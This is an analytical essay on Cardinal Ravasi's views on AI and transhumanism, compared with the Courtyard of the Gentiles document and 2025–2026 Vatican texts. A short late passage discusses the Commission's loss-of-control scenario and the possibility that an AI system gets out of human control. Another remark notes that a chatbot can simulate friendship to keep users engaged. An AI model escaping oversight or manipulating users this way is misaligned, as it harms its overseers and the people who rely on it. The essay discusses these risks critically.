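Ravasi returned to the subject on 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when he presented a Courtyard of the Gentiles document on AI at the Italian embassy to the Holy See. He called for "well-founded criticism and watchful acceptance", as Di Bussolo reported in *Intelligenza artificiale, servono "una critica fondata e un'adesione sorvegliata"*. Using labels from Umberto Eco's 1964 book on mass culture, he rejected the attitudes of both the "apocalyptic", who regard AI as a degeneration, and the "integrated", who embrace it without asking any ethical questions.

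He also warned against an almost idolatrous worship of AI. At the same event, Giuliano Amato, a former Italian prime minister who chairs the Courtyard's scientific committee, raised a different religious worry, saying that we are creatures and cannot play at being God. Ravasi had raised the possibility of playing God in relation to redesigning the genome, but not in relation to AI in this interview.

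Ravasi said that ethical judgement and control matter especially for "strong" AI, which he described as having self-awareness and autonomy. The dangers he then named were practical. He said that machines take over the exhausting jobs and then spread to others, leaving large pockets of unemployment, that the best tools reach the rich North of the world and not its peripheries, and that war ends up being the field in which AI develops most. None of these dangers requires a self-aware machine, so his own list is a good argument for putting the emphasis on something other than strong AI.

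When asked who should monitor AI, Ravasi put international politics first and science second, followed by the churches, other spiritual movements and the world of culture. He trusts science more than technology because technology "proceeds mechanically", while science allows for questions. That distinction is hard to apply to AI, where the same people in the same company often work on both the science and the technology. He left the companies themselves off the list, although five years earlier he had said they held the real power. He also did not say what any of these monitors could do if they found something wrong.

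### The Courtyard's document

The Courtyard's scientific committee, not Ravasi, wrote the document he was presenting, and approved it on 28 October 2022. It appeared in May 2023 in the Cortile dei Gentili's *Intelligenza artificiale*, with essays by individual members. Ravasi contributed a letter of support, signed as founder, in which he praises the work as concrete and complete and urges the committee to continue. He does not discuss any of the document's arguments, so the letter is not evidence that he agrees with each of them.

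The volume's subtitle, *distingue frequenter*, comes from the Jesuit schools' maxim *numquam nega, raro adfirma, distingue frequenter* ("never deny, seldom affirm, distinguish often"). Carlo Maria Polvani, the committee's secretary, explained at the embassy that denying something closes off paths and affirming it too readily can trap you.

The committee applies the maxim first to the term "artificial intelligence". It doubts that the term has a rigorous definition or ever will. People use it for basic research on computation, for attempts to simulate human thought, for the automation of farms, factories and services, and for systems that control how people behave. The committee attributes some of the confusion in public debate to how evocative the phrase is. It also cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who objected more than forty years earlier to calling such research "artificial intelligence".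 The committee holds that algorithms capture only part of human intelligence, and not the most important part, however powerful computers become. This comes closer to the demystification Ravasi wanted than anything in the Madrid lecture.

The committee finds few ethical problems in the growth of knowledge about computation, which it compares to progress in physics or chemistry. It still wants ethical scrutiny of research methods and possible consequences. It sees clear wrongs in applications, such as controlling people's behaviour and ideas until they have no real free choice, stripping workers of their dignity in the name of efficiency, and imposing an algorithm's model on judges. It wants binding law for these applications.

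The committee leaves the direction of research that tries to reproduce human thought, and even emotions, to the conscience of researchers, supported by religious and other moral communities. It argues that law deals with certain or probable harms, and nobody can yet say what harm such research might do to future generations.

The committee itself gives a reason to doubt this division. Earlier in the document, it warns that many actions that are each blameless can add up to an unacceptable result, as with pollution, and that only moral and legal rules can prevent this. AI research can go wrong in the same way, since a conscientious researcher may decline a project that a competitor then takes up. Lawmakers can also address uncertain harm. Environmental law, for example, sometimes restricts a substance before anyone has proved that it is dangerous.

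The committee also breaks its own maxim when it says that self-awareness, freedom and relationships between persons cannot be simulated. A chatbot can simulate a friendship well enough to keep someone talking all night. The claim that a simulated friendship is not a real one would have been easier to defend.

It is more pessimistic than Ravasi about regulation. It describes common rules as hard to imagine, even among the most important and populous countries, and expresses hope that Europe will provide a model. Ravasi gives the first responsibility to international politics without mentioning this difficulty.

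### Columns and talks since 2023

Ravasi's thinking shifted most clearly in *La Repubblica* on 9 February 2024, shortly after Elon Musk announced that his company Neuralink had implanted a chip in a patient's brain. The Pirelli Foundation's *Talking again about humanism, research and culture* quotes him as saying that the radical difference between human beings and AI lies in "conscience, in feeling, in passion, in tenderness" and "perhaps not in reason", where AI may be more sophisticated.

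That is a considerable concession, because Christian tradition regards the gift of intelligence as essential to being made in God's image, according to the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025). Still, it is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, since in Madrid he had already drawn on Pascal to distinguish human beings by their knowledge that they must die.

The strength of Ravasi's new position depends partly on what he meant by the Italian word *coscienza*, which he presumably used and which means both "conscience" and "consciousness". If he meant consciousness, he is close to the contributors to La Civiltà Cattolica, who think it is what makes us human. They consider it naive to define humanity by emotions, as the rest of his list does. Tenderness is a poor test in any case, because a machine can produce tender words and some people seldom do. Ravasi's argument requires that the machine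 fe
 nothing when it produces them, and AI's success at reasoning is little evidence either way.

In the same piece he speaks of "implanting humanism" in AI. He probably means that the people who build AI should be educated in more than engineering, since a literal reading would conflict with his view that machines lack humanism. Naso reported in *Ravasi* that he said something similar at the 2025 Trento Festival of Economics, where he insisted that AI is not a curse and that people should govern it without separating it from art and creativity.

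On these occasions, as in 2017, Ravasi cited Steve Jobs, the founder of Apple, in support of uniting technology and the humanities. He likes Jobs's remark, made at the launch of the iPad 2 in March 2011, that this union makes the heart sing, and in 2017 he treated it as a kind of spiritual testament. Jobs is an odd authority for someone who had warned of technology companies' power to create myths.

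Ravasi was still speaking publicly about AI and transhumanism on 25 June 2026, when he talked with the journalist Roberto Sommella in Rome (Radio Radicale, *Dialogo sul futuro dell'Uomo*, 2026). A month earlier, Pope Leo XIV had published the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*. Introducing it in *Discorso di apertura*, Parolin (2026) said it treats AI as a historic turning point.

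## How his views compare with Vatican documents of 2025 and 2026

*Magnifica humanitas* has the most authority of three Vatican texts from 2025 and 2026 that take up questions Ravasi had been asking for years. It is an encyclical, a letter in which a pope teaches in his own name, and the Church expects Catholics to accept its teaching. Pope Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). At its presentation ten days later, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández pointed out that the subtitle reads "in the time of" artificial intelligence, not "on" it, which is why the encyclical also deals with war (*Discorso di Sua Eminenza Card. Víctor Manuel Fernández*, 2026). Ravasi likewise treats AI as one of several developments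 that unsettle the idea of the human person.

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, on 28 January 2025. The second of these Vatican departments had absorbed Ravasi's Council in 2022. Pope Francis approved the note, but it ranks well below an encyclical.

Of the 2025 and 2026 documents, the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?"), published in March 2026, deals most directly with transhumanism. Nine theologians under Javier Prades López prepared it. Leo XIV approved its publication, but the Commission advises the Vatican and does not teach in the pope's name, so Catholics may dispute its arguments.

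### Defining the two movements

In paragraph 14, the International Theological Commission defines transhumanism as "a philosophical movement" whose followers believe that people can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits, especially ageing and death. Ravasi calls transhumanism a scientific project and uses the word "philosophical" only for posthumanism. In paragraph 15, the Commission describes posthumanists in the strict sense as critics of traditional humanism who doubt that there is a human form worth preserving and treat the boundary between human and machine as fluid.

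In the Commission's account, transhumanists put human beings at the centre and want to give individuals more powers, while posthumanists reject that central place. The Commission accuses transhumanists of naive and arrogant presumption and posthumanists of escapism. Its contrast is more accurate than Ravasi's, probably because the Commission draws on the movements' own writers. It cites Bostrom and an anthology co-edited by Max More on transhumanism, and Braidotti and Ferrando on posthumanism.

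However, when the Commission criticises the movements in paragraphs 57 to 62, it mostly drops the distinction and describes a single mindset, much as Ravasi did with his compound word. It objects to a negative judgement on the human condition, a dream of perfect individuals, a possible split between a superior humanity and a doomed one, and a low opinion of religion. But Braidotti does not want to perfect the individual, since she rejects the idea of a self-contained individual. The Commission also calls the mindset "neo-Gnosticism", after ancient religious groups that hoped to free the soul from matter. The label fits people who want to upload their minds, but not Braidotti. The complaint about religion fits the secular majority in the old membership surveys better than it fits Mormon and Christian transhumanists.

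The Commission treats the religious history of the idea better than Ravasi does. In paragraph 24, it cites Dante's *trasumanar* as the correct meaning of going beyond the human. It holds that the desire to surpass oneself belongs to human nature, and objects only when surpassing the human means replacing or suppressing it. The Commission answers Ravasi's open question about Adam's sin by saying that the wish for more than a human life is good, but that transhumanists seek its fulfilment in the wrong place.

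### The body

The documents are closest to Ravasi's views on the body. In paragraph 47, the International Theological Commission draws the same contrast as Ravasi between having a body and being one. It describes people who remodel themselves until each "is no longer his or her body but 'owns' a body". The Commission says they exalt an ideal body and cannot love the real one, which tires and ages. Its examples are cosmetic surgery and drugs that affect mood or concentration. At Deusto, Ravasi was more lenient about cosmetic medicine.

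The documents also provide the account of soul and body that Ravasi's argument needed. According to paragraph 16 of the Vatican note, spirit and matter in a person form a single nature, so the body is not an outer shell. In paragraph 62, the Commission adds that the immortal soul organises matter into a living body, and in paragraph 134 it rejects both "spiritualistic and materialistic" reductions of the human being. Ravasi presented two traditions in Madrid without choosing between them. The documents follow the Aristotelian one, in a stronger form than his. This account supports both of his charges against transhumanists, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that there is an immortal soul.

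The Commission goes further than Ravasi on disability in paragraph 118. It regards dependence and vulnerability as part of every human life, and disability as an inescapable element of a disabled person's identity that can also be an occasion for "good, wisdom and beauty". It adds that God does not directly will congenital disabilities. This seriously challenges anyone who measures a life by its abilities, but it makes some medical decisions harder. For parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, the implant seems to interfere with her identity if deafness will be an inescapable part of who she is. Yet the Commission also welcomes what medicine has done for people's health, and it admits that the subject is "very delicate" and needs more study.

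The Commission says almost as little about enhancement as Ravasi does, and it draws no clearer line between enhancement and treatment. In paragraph 55 it asks how far people may go in improving their performance and overcoming their limits, and answers that they must balance what is technically possible against what is "humanly sensible". The doctors of the woman with the memory chip could not use this standard to decide where to set the chip. The Commission also lists artificial fertilisation among the applications of enhancement, although most couples who seek it do so because they cannot conceive.

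### Dignity as a gift

Ravasi never quite settled whether dignity depends on relationships. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith had already answered that question in its April 2024 declaration *Dignitas infinita*, which distinguishes four senses of dignity. A torturer behaves without moral dignity, a family sleeping in a railway station lives without social dignity, and a patient in despair may feel that her life has lost its existential dignity. All of them keep their ontological dignity, which nobody can earn or lose.

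The International Theological Commission builds on this declaration. It says in paragraph 2 that dignity is a gift, not something people construct or acquire, and in paragraph 109 that God bestows it. Paragraphs 119 to 121 then explain how a person's identity matures through relationships with other people. So a man in a permanent coma has full dignity, although he can no longer develop his identity by talking with anyone. This is clearer than Ravasi's account, but the Commission is less careful when it quotes Benedict XVI, who wrote that human beings establish their worth "by placing themselves in relation with others and with God". Read alone, that sentence would exclude the man in the coma as easily as Ravasi's statements would.

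The Commission's account also rests on a relationship, but with God. According to paragraph 100, every human being exists because God has thought of, willed and loved that person. Ravasi could use this to answer the objection about a patient whom everyone has abandoned, since God would not have abandoned him. But in Madrid Ravasi was looking for an idea of human nature that people with different values could share, and many of them do not believe in God. *Dignitas infinita* says that reason alone can recognise ontological dignity, but a non-believer who agrees that nobody may mistreat the man in the coma still needs a reason why bare human existence is enough for dignity. Ravasi's language of relation at least lets her start from what she owes her neighbour.

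The idea of a gift also suggests an answer to Ravasi's question about people with redesigned genomes. A child does not choose her genome, and if God wills every human existence, she has the same dignity whatever doctors altered. This answer works only if she still counts as human, which was also the difficulty in Ravasi's account. In paragraphs 58 and 59 the Commission worries more about people without enhancements. It fears that they could come to seem "superfluous", and that shared institutions such as hospitals and schools would lose their basis if enhanced people no longer had the same needs as everyone else.

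### The wish to overcome death

Ravasi responds to the hope of amortality mainly by recommending that people learn to face death. The International Theological Commission offers a rival hope. In paragraph 13, it lists four ways of dealing with finitude: treating the finite as all there is, escaping into a "fictitious infinity", coming to terms with limits, or living in the tension between finite and infinite while hoping for a fulfilment that only God can give. The Commission chooses the last. Early Christian writers such as Irenaeus and Athanasius taught that God became human so that humans could share God's life. In paragraph 161, the Commission calls this deification the exact opposite of transhumanists' attempt to deify themselves.

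The Commission also looks forward to the resurrection of the flesh, while Ravasi wrote in his 2019 review that answers about what follows death are bound to remain unresolved. The difference may partly reflect the audience, since he was writing for a business newspaper and the Commission was writing theology. But the resurrection supports the argument about the body. If a person is her body, a Christian who hopes for eternal life must hope for a bodily one, and an uploaded mind would be a poor substitute.

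The Commission's best argument on death, which Ravasi did not make in Madrid, is in paragraphs 97 and 98. The Commission asks what progress can do for the people whom history has already crushed, and answers that history has no human fulfilment without justice for its victims. A treatment for ageing, however good, would come too late for them. Christians hope that God will raise the dead and do them justice. A transhumanist can accept that medicine will never do this and still ask why that is a reason to refuse a longer life.

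The Commission is less fair when it suggests, in paragraph 57, that transhumanists begin from "resentment" towards life as it is. Some may, but a woman of eighty who takes an anti-ageing drug to see her grandchildren grow up is not rejecting her life. The Commission itself warns in the document's first paragraph against resigning ourselves to every limitation.

### Whether a machine can be intelligent

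In the Vatican note, the two departments say that "intelligence" means different things for people and machines. According to paragraph 10, in people it is a faculty of the whole person, while in AI it means performing functions. They criticise the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, because the result depends only on the answers and not on how they were produced. In paragraph 12 they write that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think".

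This is firmer than anything Ravasi has said. In paragraph 14, the departments also use Thomas Aquinas's distinction between *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning, and *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth. This distinction could have made Ravasi's 2024 concession about reason more precise, since it allows that a machine might surpass us at step-by-step reasoning without grasping any truth.

But it is hard to know how anyone could check whether a machine thinks. A student shows that she has grasped a proof by explaining it, adapting it to a new problem and spotting a flaw in a bad version. If a machine does all three, the departments must say what it still lacks. In paragraph 31, they answer that it lacks a body and a life, because human intelligence grows through sensation, emotion and dealings with other people, while AI learns from data. This difference in development is real, but it does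 not prove that a different route could never lead to thought. In paragraph 32, the departments write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. The word "currently" limits this claim to the systems of early 2025, so their general denial that machines think needs a stronger basis.

The departments' text (paragraph 9) and the International Theological Commission's (paragraph 38) are both clearer than Ravasi about artificial general intelligence (AGI), because neither treats self-awareness as part of it. But the Commission wrongly says that AGI depends on future quantum processors, when AI developers are pursuing it with conventional chips.

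The Commission describes one way people might lose control. If they let their abilities weaken as they hand tasks to AI, they may end up asking it to manage the problems it has caused, and then be unable to stop. This is more specific than Ravasi's 2017 question about neural networks, but it leaves out the possibility that an AI system might get out of control while its operators were still fully competent.

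### Who should govern AI

Ravasi's 2022 list of monitors began with international politics. The International Theological Commission argues in paragraph 94 for international institutions that are "sufficiently authoritative and just", but that passage is about land, water and air, not AI. On AI, it notes in paragraph 36 that the developers of some systems have not disclosed their algorithms to any public authority. In paragraph 40, it expresses serious doubts about automated decisions on medical care, loans, insurance, criminal sentences and military attacks, but it gives no procedure for appealing them.

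The Commission also argues that separating good uses of technology from bad ones is not enough. Its example in paragraph 32 is the motorway, which lets people work far from home and so changes family life even if every driver behaves well. It argues that digital tools affect what and how people think. This usefully corrects the Courtyard's committee, which looked for clear wrongs mainly in AI's applications. It is also consistent with Ravasi's view of digital technology as an environment.

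The Vatican note contains more practical demands. The departments want human beings to keep ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI. In paragraph 62 they say nobody should misrepresent an AI system as a person, and in paragraph 100 they repeat Pope Francis's call to prohibit the use of weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention. Ravasi shared the worry about war but proposed no ban. Unlike his "watchful acceptance," a ban is something governments can negotiate and be held to if they break it.

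In *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Jesuit writer Spadaro (2026) reports that Leo XIV also set up a Vatican commission on AI the day after signing the encyclical, with seven Vatican institutions taking turns to coordinate it. The commission can coordinate the Vatican's work on AI but has no authority over the companies that build it. Ravasi was similarly limited when he led the Council for Culture, where he could convene scientists and cardinals but could not regulate companies such as Google.

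### Whether Ravasi influenced the documents

One documented link between Ravasi and these documents is a speech Pope Francis gave to the assembly of Ravasi's Council on 18 November 2017. Francis said that the fundamental concepts of anthropology were often called into question and needed further examination. The International Theological Commission quoted the speech nine years later, in paragraph 4 of its text, to introduce its subject. The Commission does not cite Ravasi where it defines and criticises transhumanism, and he was not among the nine theologians who prepared the text. He does not appear to have commented publicly on any of the three documents.

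Shared sources explain most of the resemblance. Ravasi and the Commission both rely on Genesis 1:27 and cite Ricoeur. The Commission's central idea about relationships, that people find themselves only through a sincere gift of themselves, comes from the Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et spes* of 1965. Even the contrast between having a body and being one was already widely known. The Catholic philosopher Gabriel Marcel had published *Being and Having* in 1935.
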